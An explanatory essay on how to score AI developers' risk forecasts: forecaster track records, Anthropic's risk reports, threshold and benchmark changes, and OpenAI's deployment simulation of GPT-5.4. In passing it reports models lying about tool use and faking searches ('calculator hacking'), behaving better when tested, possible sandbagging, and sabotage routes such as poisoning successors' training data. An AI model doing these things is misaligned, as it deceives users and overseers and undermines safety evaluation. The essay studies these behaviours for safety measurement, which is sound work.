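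These results required many questions. Atanasov and Himmelstein advise well-resourced organisers to start with thousands of forecasters, ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and then pick the top 2%. Small tournaments provide much less evidence. *Human judgement forecasting tournaments* describes two rounds of COVID-19 forecasting by public health practitioners in England. Only nine people took part in both, and their scores in the two rounds were barely correlated. Nine people are too few to tell whether skill persisted. A developer's risk team would usually have the same difficulty.

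Himmelstein and colleagues studied how to predict forecasters' accuracy before they have much of a record. Tests of traits such as intelligence were useful predictors at first, and past performance became the stronger predictor as results came in. This resembles partial pooling, with general facts about a person informing the estimate until results accumulate. A developer could similarly give its risk assessors a few dozen quick questions about AI before relying on their judgement of a new model.

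### When staff leave

If skill belongs to people, a company's record should count for less when they go. Suppose the employees who made the imaginary lab's first four predictions have left. One of those four held, and the two predictions made by the present team both held. With the same group average of 80% and *k* = 12, the estimates are:

| Whose record | Predictions that held | Pooled estimate |
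|---|---|---|
| The company | 3 of 6 | 70% |
| The people who left | 1 of 4 | 66% |
| The present team | 2 of 2 | 83% |

The lab looks worse than its competitors if it is judged on all the company's past predictions, and slightly better than them if it is judged only on those the present team made. It therefore has an obvious reason to prefer being judged on the team's record.

However, some of the skill may stay behind when forecasters leave. The Good Judgment Project put its superforecasters in elite teams, so their later success was partly due to that setting. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* concludes that the project partly discovered superforecasters and partly created them.

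Experiments within the project also support this. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023) report in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* that training in probabilistic reasoning improved accuracy by 6% to 11% a year. In all four years, forecasters randomly assigned to teams of roughly 10 to 15 were more accurate than people working alone. More than half the improvement from training, teamwork and the elite teams came from reducing noise, or random scatter in the forecasts.

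A company can keep its training materials and review procedures after its best forecaster resigns, so it should keep some credit for the old record, though we can't tell from the tournaments how much. The departing forecaster may also do worse at a new employer with poorer data or less careful colleagues.

### Superforecasters on AI

Skill in one subject may not carry over to another. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock that found a correlation of only 0.39 between experts' calibration inside their specialty and outside it. Kokotajlo cautioned in 2019 that the Good Judgment Project's questions were mainly about geopolitical events a few years away at most, so the results did not directly show how well anyone could predict advanced AI.

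*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months took six to 18. Todd took the formal forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes the panel as a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders and others.

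| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above the average of each group) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
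| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions, was about 2054. Todd, who had put the chance of this happening by December 2027 at 7%, reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

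The superforecasters' misses are not independent, so their record is less terrible than it looks. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could be sure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue or slow down again, and many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the two trends. Anyone who misjudged the trend would have been wrong about most of the questions in the table, so the table is closer to one bad forecast than to four.

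The forecasting record mostly covers what AI can do. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Predictions of harm depend on both AI's abilities and its effects on the world, so it isn't obvious which record should count when a superforecaster estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe.

The company leaders' good results in Todd's comparison call for the same care. They knew what their own laboratories were building, and they had commercial reasons to talk up progress. Their optimism made their forecasts more accurate because progress was fast. An executive who is also optimistic about safety would underestimate risk, and the comparison does not test for that.

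People can also keep a public record that does not depend on an employer. Kokotajlo later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario with many dated predictions about AI. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) publicly graded the scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Readers know who made the predictions, so they can take the result into account when the same people make new ones.

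### Anthropic's move from one model to the whole company

Anthropic has tried both a signed report that concentrates on one model and a report on the whole company. The signed report, published in October 2025, was a trial run for assessments that the company's safety policy might later require. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on Claude Opus 4, the company's most capable model when the writing began, and discusses later models only briefly. The announcement named four authors and two internal reviewers, and METR reviewed the work externally.

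The February 2026 risk report has no authors on its title page. Anthropic described it as "a risk assessment of Anthropic's activities as a whole", but most of the analysis still concerned the company's strongest model, by then Opus 4.6. The chapter on known chemical and biological weapons also covered Claude Sonnet 4, the most capable model with the company's lighter protections.

There are good reasons to assess the whole company. Risk depends on security, monitoring and access controls as well as on the model, and a company may use a model internally before releasing it. Some harms could also pass from one model to another. Anthropic considered routes to sabotage that included a model poisoning the training data of later models or leaving hidden weaknesses in code to help them. If Opus 4.6 did either and the damage appeared a year later, assessors who kept a separate record for each model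 might attribute the damage to the wrong one.

But the change makes the two reports harder to compare. Bowman and colleagues called the sabotage risk "very low, but not completely negligible", and Anthropic used almost the same words in February. The two forecasts may not be equivalent, because the second covered more of the company's models and its main model was more capable. Better safeguards may have offset the extra risk, or the phrase may have been broad enough to cover both levels of risk.

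A signed report gives outsiders particular people to question and puts those people's reputations at stake. It can also show disagreements, as when Bowman and colleagues wrote that they did not endorse every concern their reviewers had raised. But authors may take the blame for a release that somebody else approved. If they expect that, they may write more vaguely or exaggerate every risk.

A company-level record makes the organisation that decides on releases answer for its predictions, even if everyone who wrote them has left. But a single record for the whole company can hide that one team is consistently wrong about cyberattacks while another predicts biological risks well. Blaming the model or the method is worse for accountability. A company can shed a bad record by retiring the model, without losing anything else. Finding a fault in a test helps engineers fix it, but somebody is still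 responsible for choosing to rely on that test.

The track record should therefore belong to the company, but each entry should list the models, test versions, authors and reviewers. Readers could then regroup the predictions and check whether a good average depends on people who have left or tests that no longer exist. The company should say in advance which grouping it will use to judge itself, so that it can't choose the most flattering one later. If the authors move to a competitor, readers can consider their past accuracy when judging their predictions there, but the first company remains responsible for the predictions it published.

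## Keeping results comparable when tests and thresholds change

A company-wide record helps only if its entries measure the same thing. A company could make a threshold harder to reach and then publish the same verdict as the year before, and a reader comparing the two verdicts would wrongly conclude that nothing had changed.

### How a series breaks

A test saturates when models do so well on it that a better model could hardly score higher. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had saturated by February 2026. In April, Claude Mythos Preview beat the best human performance on every task in the company's research-automation suite, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the model's system card. In August, Anthropic assessed an unreleased model it calls Model 2 and was less confident than before, because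 the company's most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*.

Outside testers have the same problem. METR measures the length of tasks a model can complete by how many hours they would take a person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the upper limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

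When a test saturates, developers may turn to evidence that is harder to compare. In February, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR recommended a bigger survey with finer options. That would be better, but Anthropic could compare the results with February's only if it also asked the old question.

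Scores also change when someone replaces the person, program or answer key that marks the answers. In 2026 the research group Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in its FrontierMath test. Scores rose, although the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. If every error had made a right answer count as wrong, a perfect model would have scored 58% on the old version. So anyone judging an early forecast about FrontierMath, such as Todd's 32%, has to say which version counts.

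Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best, for example with better prompts and tools. In February 2025, Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* predicted a score of 54% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by early 2026 with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation. A developer that improves its elicitation between two releases could therefore report a large gain that has little to do with the new model.

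Developers also change their thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports. Anthropic made the change on 26 May 2026 and said the new wording better tracks the threat it is concerned about.

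In February 2025, OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 a medium risk for persuasion, the danger that a model could be used to change people's beliefs or actions. In April it revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that defines its capability thresholds, and stopped tracking persuasion under it, planning to address the risk through usage rules and other policies. OpenAI's later assessments therefore don't show whether its models became more dangerous persuaders. In the same revision, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of areas for further research, gave AI self-improvement its own category, and removed the low and medium levels.

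### Repairing the series

The most direct way to keep results comparable is to run old models on the new test. Epoch AI did this for a selection of notable models after correcting FrontierMath. Anthropic's research-automation results for Mythos Preview also include two older models. On one task, speeding up a piece of code, Mythos Preview's best result was a 399-fold speedup, compared with 252-fold for Claude Opus 4.5 and 190-fold for the newer Opus 4.6. Since Opus 4.6 did worse than the older Opus 4.5, a single task is a poor basis for a trend.

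Rerunning old models also helps to score old predictions. Suppose a developer concludes in 2026 that a model cannot do something, and in 2027 the same model does it with better tools. The 2026 conclusion was wrong if it was about what the model could do with any tools, but not if it was only about the tools available in 2026. The developer should run the old model with both sets of tools, which requires keeping the model after retiring it.

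Running new models on old tests is easier, because the new model is already available. Once a test has saturated, it shows little about how much better the new model is, but it can still reveal that an ability has got worse or that the model is underperforming on purpose.

A developer can also keep the same set of questions or tasks in every version of a test. The set should include some that no current model can solve, or models will soon solve nearly all of it. The developer must also keep the set secret so that it doesn't end up in training data. Anthropic had Mythos 5 review a draft of the August risk report, and the review noted that some evaluations had leaked into training data. The Next Web reports that Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair.

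If only the grader has changed, the developer can regrade the old answers with the new grader. Suppose last year's model scored 40% with the old grader and this year's model scores 58% with the new one. If the new grader gives last year's answers 50%, ten of the 18 points come from the grader and eight from the model. The developer should also run the old grader on the new answers. If that gives 45%, the model gained five points under the old grader and eight under the new one, and the developer should publish both figures. A developer can avoid the problem for a while by keeping the grader fixed, as OpenAI did when it forecast common failures.

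A fixed correction cannot always convert old test scores into new ones. Anthropic's update to its virology test lowered one model's score and raised another's, so no single adjustment could have worked for both.

When a developer rewords a threshold, it also needs to report whether its models meet the old wording and the new one. In August 2026, Anthropic judged that its models may provide significant uplift to the relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold for novel weapons. The old threshold used the words "significantly help", and on a plain reading the models may have crossed it.

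Anthropic could reply that it never read the old wording so broadly. *CB Threat Models*, another summary of the Mythos Preview system card, describes the threshold in April as performance at the level of a world-leading expert or top research team. Mythos Preview fell short because, among other things, it over-engineered its plans and could not reliably tell workable approaches from unworkable ones. Anthropic's practice may have changed less than its wording, but outsiders who had relied on the wording could not have known that.

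Whether a forecast was right can depend on how the threshold is worded. Suppose someone forecast in February that an Anthropic model had a 30% chance of crossing the novel-weapons threshold by the end of August. The forecast's squared error is 0.49 if the old wording counts and a model crossed the threshold under it, and 0.09 if the new wording counts. Scorers should use the wording in force when the forecast was made.

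### Linking two tests through shared items

Sometimes a developer cannot rerun everything. It may have deleted an old model, or a test may cost too much to repeat. Item response theory, a branch of statistics that examiners use to compare people who sat different exams, can then put two tests on one scale. Its basic formula is

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time. Rearranging the formula gives

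ln(P/(1 − P)) = *a*(θ − *b*),

so with *a* = 1, the logarithm of the odds of success is the gap between ability and difficulty.

The predictions depend only on the gap between a model's ability and an item's difficulty. Adding five to every ability and every difficulty would leave them unchanged, so someone has to choose a zero point. Two separate tests have separate zero points, so their scores can't be compared unless the tests share some items or some models took both.

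Suppose a test suite has 50 easy tasks and 50 medium ones, and the developer replaces the easy tasks with 50 hard ones. Model A, tested only on the old suite, scored 70%. Model B, tested only on the new suite, scored 60%, so it looks worse.

To link the suites, let *a* = 1 for every task and set the difficulty of the medium tasks to 0. Model A solved 50% of them, so its ability is 0. Model B solved 80%, so its ability is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. Model A solved 90% of the easy tasks, which puts their difficulty at −2.20. Model B solved 40% of the hard tasks, which puts theirs at 1.79. The formula then fills in the missing results:

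| | Easy tasks | Medium tasks (in both suites) | Hard tasks | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 50% | 14% (predicted) | 70% | 32% (predicted) |
| Model B | 97% (predicted) | 80% | 40% | 89% (predicted) | 60% |

Model B is better on both suites.

The comparison depends entirely on the 50 medium tasks, because they are the only ones both models took. The 95% interval for Model B's lead runs from about 0.5 to 2.3. If the suites shared only ten tasks and the percentages were the same, it would run from about −0.6 to 3.4, and the developer could not be sure which model was better. Adding more easy or hard tasks would not narrow this interval.

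Leaks are also a serious problem. If Model B would have solved 65% of the medium tasks without seeing some of them in training, its true lead would be only 0.62, and the link would make the hard tasks look harder than they are. With only two models, nobody can check whether *a* is the same for every task.

### Capability indices

A capability index extends this method to many tests at once. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) applied the same curve to a model's average score on a whole benchmark, or standard test, instead of to single tasks. They used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. A program searched for the model abilities and the benchmark difficulties and slopes that best reproduced all the scores. To fix the scale, they gave one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

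On this scale the original GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Ho and colleagues did not give the program the models' release dates, so the steady rise over time is some evidence that the scale measures something real.

But one number cannot describe a model completely. Claude models did better than the index predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high because few models have done well on them. The choice of benchmarks also affects the index, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

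Ho and colleagues also tested whether the index could reveal a sudden acceleration in AI progress. In simulations with moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. When there was no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. A developer could reasonably investigate such an alarm, but a promise to stop training whenever it went off would be hard to keep.

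Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It treats the old and corrected versions of FrontierMath as separate benchmarks, so scores from both can contribute to the index. But Epoch refits the whole statistical model as results arrive, so an AI model's index score can change even when nobody has tested it again. Anyone making a forecast about the index should therefore specify which edition will settle it.

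Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the top score has risen by 14 points a year. Epoch gave one of those models, o1-mini, a score of 137 with a 90% interval from 133 to 138, a range equal to about four months of progress. The intervals get wider as benchmarks saturate. In a simplified calculation in *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath implies an index score of 161.6, give or take 0.75, and a score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4. The actual index combines many benchmarks, but its top score is already close to 176. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174.

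Perfect scores are especially hard to handle because the formula takes 100% to mean infinite ability. An analyst might therefore replace 100% with a slightly lower score. With a slope of 1, using 99% puts the model 4.6 above the benchmark's difficulty, and using 99.9% puts it 6.9 above. Barry (2026) introduced a version of the index with better-justified uncertainty estimates in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, but Tim H (2026) soon showed in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of replacement score still affects the results.

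With Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced an internal index based on the same method. It combines internal and external benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary. The day after publishing the system card, Anthropic changed the index's name in it to avoid confusion with Epoch's index. The company later reported that its best models up to Opus 4.6 had gained about 13.6 points a year, and that Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that trend, or roughly five months ahead.

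The index result was less clear for Model 2, which scored only about 1.5 points above Mythos 5, with wide error bars. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) compares this with a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, on which Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Zvi guesses that the index underrates Model 2 because Anthropic did not give the model broad general skills. If so, the index is a poor guide to the risk from automated research, which depends on how good a model is at research.

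Outsiders also cannot recalculate an internal index. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to a summary by Globaia, METR's estimate of the index's trend was higher than Anthropic's published estimate, mainly because METR included newer unreleased models.

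Developers could instead avoid tests and track pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A developer could calculate it on the same text for years. OpenAI published its loss trend in November 2026, and Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. However, Kaplan points out that loss doesn't account for the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could differ greatly in the abilities that risk assessments are about.

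### What a common scale leaves out

Linking compares abilities, but a more able model is not always more dangerous. A 2027 model could be better at virology than a 2026 one and still pose less risk because its developer had improved the filters. A less able model can also pose more risk. Anthropic's February risk report left out the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. The filters against biological weapons were off on those platforms, which no test of ability would have revealed.

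Linking also can't be used to score a prediction that nobody made. A developer that first describes a threat model in 2027 can run its 2025 model on the new tests to learn what that model could have done, but it gave no probability for that harm in 2025. Readers can still count the omission against the developer, but they should do so separately from its forecast scores, because overlooking a danger is a different mistake from misjudging one.

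This matters for Anthropic's assessment of misaligned models, in which Anthropic lists eight routes to catastrophe and argues that each is unlikely. Zvi objects that a company learns little about unlisted routes by ruling out the ones it has prepared for. Ruling out the listed routes would be better evidence about the others if Anthropic had built its safeguards without knowing those routes, just as exam questions test a student better if the teacher hasn't already gone over them.

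Results on a common scale can still support different forecasts. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyses METR's results using item response theory, and an appendix joins two versions of METR's task suite. Four differently shaped trends fit the data equally well. One predicts that AI will become able to do tasks that take a person 125 years at some point between June 2031 and October 2033, and another predicts that this will happen between July 2028 and March 2032.

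### When to change a threshold

A developer may discover that a threshold measures the wrong thing. Keeping it would force the company to restrict harmless models or, worse, let it release dangerous ones. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary on an earlier rewrite of Anthropic's safety framework, argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow. Zvi also accepts that developers must sometimes be able to loosen their rules, or they would never dare to write strict ones.

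Zvi thinks it should be much harder to change a rule than it is now, especially just before a developer applies it to a model. A developer sets a threshold in advance because it expects to be under pressure later, when a delay would cost money and its staff would be good at finding reasons why the rule should not apply.

Anthropic reworded the novel-weapons threshold on 26 May 2026, two days before it published the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. That model probably did not prompt the change, because Anthropic judged it no more capable than the company's best existing model. Mythos 5, which Anthropic found very hard to judge against this threshold, followed on 9 June. There is no evidence that Anthropic changed the wording to make Mythos 5 easier to release, and the strict reading it was already using in April suggests it did not. Still, outsiders cannot tell from the dates alone whether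 the change was a sincere correction or was made for convenience.

A waiting period for looser thresholds would help. A developer could apply a looser threshold only to models whose training starts after it publishes the change, and apply a stricter one immediately. The developer would sometimes have to put expensive safeguards on a harmless model for a few months, which is the kind of cost Zvi wants companies to accept. If it found the old rule intolerable in the meantime, it could break the rule openly and explain why, and the violation would stay on its record.

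## Scoring forecasts of common failures: OpenAI's deployment simulation

A developer can avoid many arguments about thresholds by forecasting something it can count, such as how often its next model will lie to users. It can then find out within a few weeks whether it was right.

In deployment simulation, OpenAI predicts a new model's behaviour by having it answer real conversations that users had with an earlier model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used this method to forecast how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 ways, then measured how often it did.

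Deliberately difficult safety tests are a poor guide to such rates, because a model that fails 5% of them might fail one ordinary conversation in a thousand or one in a million. Models can also often recognise when they are being tested, and they may behave better when they do.

### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
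2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have an automated auditor search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions that an AI grader will follow for each kind, and count the failures. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecasts.

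Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 in January to look up a train time. The researchers delete GPT-5.2's answer and have GPT-5.4 write its own. If GPT-5.4 invents a search result, the grader counts one case of "lying about tools".

The method grew out of OpenAI's "production evaluations", which Williams, Raymond and Carroll described on the company's alignment blog in December 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports a pilot of the approach for a release and says the earlier work could predict whether a failure was about to become much more common. That work also found that GPT-5.1 had a habit of using its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, which the researchers call "calculator hacking".

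The 2026 study covers the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before answering. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, some 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. They used only ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and automatically removed identifying details. They excluded enterprise customers, OpenAI staff, the coding tool Codex, software that outside developers build on the models, and any conversation with an attached file.

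Eleven of the 20 categories are kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine are forms of deception. GPT-5 Thinking graded all the real and simulated replies. The researchers already had the real rates for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 when they simulated those releases, so only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were a proper test.

The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One uses OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real conversations in which models had misbehaved before. For each of nine kinds of disallowed content, the researchers plotted three earlier models' test scores against their real failure rates, fitted a line through these only three points, and used it to forecast GPT-5.4's failure rate. GPT-5.4 made no errors on the test for non-violent wrongdoing, so the forecast was 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies, but the real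 rate was 11.4.

The previous-rate baseline is a forecast that each failure will be exactly as common in the new model as in the last one. Making this forecast takes no skill, like forecasting the average chance of rain every morning, so a method that cannot improve on it has not shown that it can predict rates.

### When the researchers fixed their forecasts

Researchers preregister a study by depositing its predictions and methods in a registry before they see the results, so that they cannot change them later without anyone noticing. Williams and colleagues first registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026. They say this was before the release, but the model seems to have been released a day earlier. OpenAI dated the system card 5 March, and the measurement period, which was due to begin seven days after release, began on 12 March. The delay hardly matters, because the two weeks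 they were forecasting had not started.

A more important change came after the release, when the researchers made their simulation more realistic. They registered new forecasts on 20 April, more than three weeks after the measurement period had ended. They kept the same categories, dates, hypotheses and scoring rule, and nobody on the team looked at the results until 21 April. The final forecasts were therefore outcome-blinded, meaning that the researchers fixed them after the events had happened but before seeing the results. OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), calls them "pre-registered" and leaves out this history.

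A late forecast is weaker evidence than an early one, even if it is blind. By 20 April, people had been using GPT-5.4 for over six weeks, so OpenAI employees could have heard from colleagues or users how it was behaving. There is no sign that this influenced the forecasts.

After seeing the results, the researchers found two errors in the registered numbers. One had weakened the Challenging Prompts forecasts. The other, a copying mistake, put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which weakened the previous-rate baseline. Both errors had made the simulation look better by comparison. The researchers corrected them and published the results for every stage.

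### Scoring two of the forecasts

The scoring rule was the binomial negative log-likelihood, which is the logarithmic score applied to counts, with the sign reversed so that lower is better. If a forecaster gives every reply a probability *p* of containing some failure, and the failure turns up in *K* of *N* replies, the score is

−[*K* ln(*p*) + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)].

Like the logarithmic score, this is a proper scoring rule with no limit on the penalty for a forecast of zero. To avoid such forecasts, the researchers added half a failure to each count and one to the number of replies. If a simulation of 200,000 replies contained no failures, the forecast would be about 0.25 failures per 100,000 replies.

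Two failures became slightly more than three times as common with GPT-5.4. Lying about tools rose from 65.0 to 206.8 per 100,000 replies, and calculator hacking rose from 11.0 to 35.2. The simulation's forecasts were 198.2 and 1.7. For calculator hacking, the forecast's score per 100,000 replies is

−[35.2 × ln(0.000017) + 99,964.8 × ln(0.999983)] = 386.6 + 1.7, or about 388.

The same calculation gives the other scores:

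| | Calculator hacking | Lying about tools |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation's forecast (per 100,000) | 1.7 | 198.2 |
| Previous rate | 11.0 | 65.0 |
| Observed rate | 35.2 | 206.8 |
| Simulation's score | 388 | 1,485 |
| Previous rate's score | 332 | 1,582 |
| Best possible score | 315 | 1,485 |

Even a perfect forecast does not score zero, because someone who knows the exact rate still can't tell which replies will fail.

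The simulation forecast the rate of lying about tools almost exactly. But it predicted that calculator hacking would almost disappear, when the behavior actually became more common, and the forecast rate was 21 times too low.

### No overall gain over the previous rates

Across all 20 categories, the simulation scored slightly worse than the previous-rate baseline. Five categories account for nearly all of the difference:

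| Failure | Simulation's score minus previous rate's score (per 100,000 replies) |
|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | +100 |
| Calculator hacking | +57 |
| Concealed uncertainty | +14 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | −10 |
| Lying about tools | −97 |
| The other 15 together | +2 |
| Total | +65 |

The researchers tested whether the difference could be chance. If the two methods were equally good, each category's difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign, so they tried all 1,048,576 combinations of signs. About 66% of the combinations favoured the simulation at least as strongly as the real result did (p = 0.66), so the study provides no evidence that the simulation predicts rates better than repeating the old ones.

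The table also shows that a few kinds of failure decided the total. Without the fabricated facts category, it would have favoured the simulation by 35. The scoring rule gives common failures much more weight than rare ones. The forecast for extremist content was 1.3 per 100,000 and the real rate was 4.6, a miss by a factor of 3.5, yet this category moved the total by only about one point. Williams and colleagues say they care more about large multiplicative errors, but they chose the likelihood for their tests because it suits counts. Counting categories instead of adding scores doesn't help the simulation much either, since it did better in only 11 of the 20.

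Results for the earlier versions of the forecasts, which Williams and colleagues also report, are similar:

| Version | Better than previous rate | p | Better than Challenging Prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March forecasts | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April forecasts | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| 20 April forecasts, errors corrected | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

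The simulation probably predicts rates better than the Challenging Prompts do. But the final p-value of 0.047 depends on corrections the researchers made after seeing the outcomes, and they warn against treating it as confirmation.

OpenAI's announcement contains more flattering figures. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, and Williams and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale, over 60 forecasts for three models. But some failures are always far more common than others, so a forecaster can get a high correlation just by knowing which ones are common. On the published GPT-5.4 rates, the correlation is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the previous-rate baseline, and the median error is about a factor of 1.5 for both.

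### Predicting which failures will get worse

The simulation did better at predicting direction. Over three successive releases, there were 13 cases in which the real rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them, and the Challenging Prompts got it right in seven. The simulation's one mistake was predicting that sexual content would become rarer in GPT-5.2, when it rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000.

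The gap narrows a little if three cases concerning extremism are excluded. Every model had a perfect score on extremism in Challenging Prompts, so that test could not predict the direction of change, and these cases account for three of its six mistakes. In the remaining ten cases, the simulation was right in nine and Challenging Prompts in seven. For changes smaller than a factor of 1.5, the simulation was right in eight of 14 cases and Challenging Prompts in nine.

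Still, 12 out of 13 is a good result, and the previous-rate baseline can't provide this information because it always predicts no change. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the 92% success rate without mentioning that the simulation did not improve on the previous rates overall. A developer could use both findings by taking the previous rate as its forecast and treating a large simulated change as a reason to investigate.

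Williams and colleagues also point out that the simulation came closer than the previous rate for eight of the 11 GPT-5.4 failures whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison is biased against the baseline, because a forecast of no change has to be wrong for failures selected for having changed a lot. Before a release, nobody knows which failures those will be.

OpenAI used its first GPT-5.4 estimates mainly as a warning system. In the system card, it concluded that the release was "unlikely to produce very significant increases in disallowed or misaligned behavior". According to the later study, hate then roughly doubled, lying about tools and calculator hacking tripled, and extremist content rose more than fivefold, from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000. All remained rare. Whether OpenAI's conclusion was wrong depends on the meaning of "very significant", which OpenAI had not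 defined.

### The simulated environment and the changed conversations

A forecast can fail because the simulation differs from the real product, or because people talk to the new model about different things. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running one more simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered conversations taken from its own users. That splits the error into two factors:

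real rate / forecast = (real rate / rate simulated on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (rate simulated on GPT-5.4's conversations / forecast)

Only the environment differs in the first factor, and only the conversations differ in the second. The two can offset each other, for example if the environment doubles a forecast and the change in conversations halves it.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from what ChatGPT users get, and they have since fixed this.

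This is encouraging, because OpenAI can improve its software but can't control what people ask. A developer can also check the environment before a release, by simulating the old model on that model's own conversations and comparing the result with its real record. It can measure the effect of changed conversations only after the release.

Failure rates also change during a single model's deployment. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within a deployment than from one model to the next. OpenAI was changing its instructions to the models during those weeks, so some of the variation may not come from users. The researchers sampled old conversations from a long period and now think using only the most recent ones would have been better.

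Tools make the environment much harder to copy. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read files, change them or contact other computers. If an unreleased model did this on live systems, it could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict. The researchers therefore had another AI model simulate the tools' responses. They gave this simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

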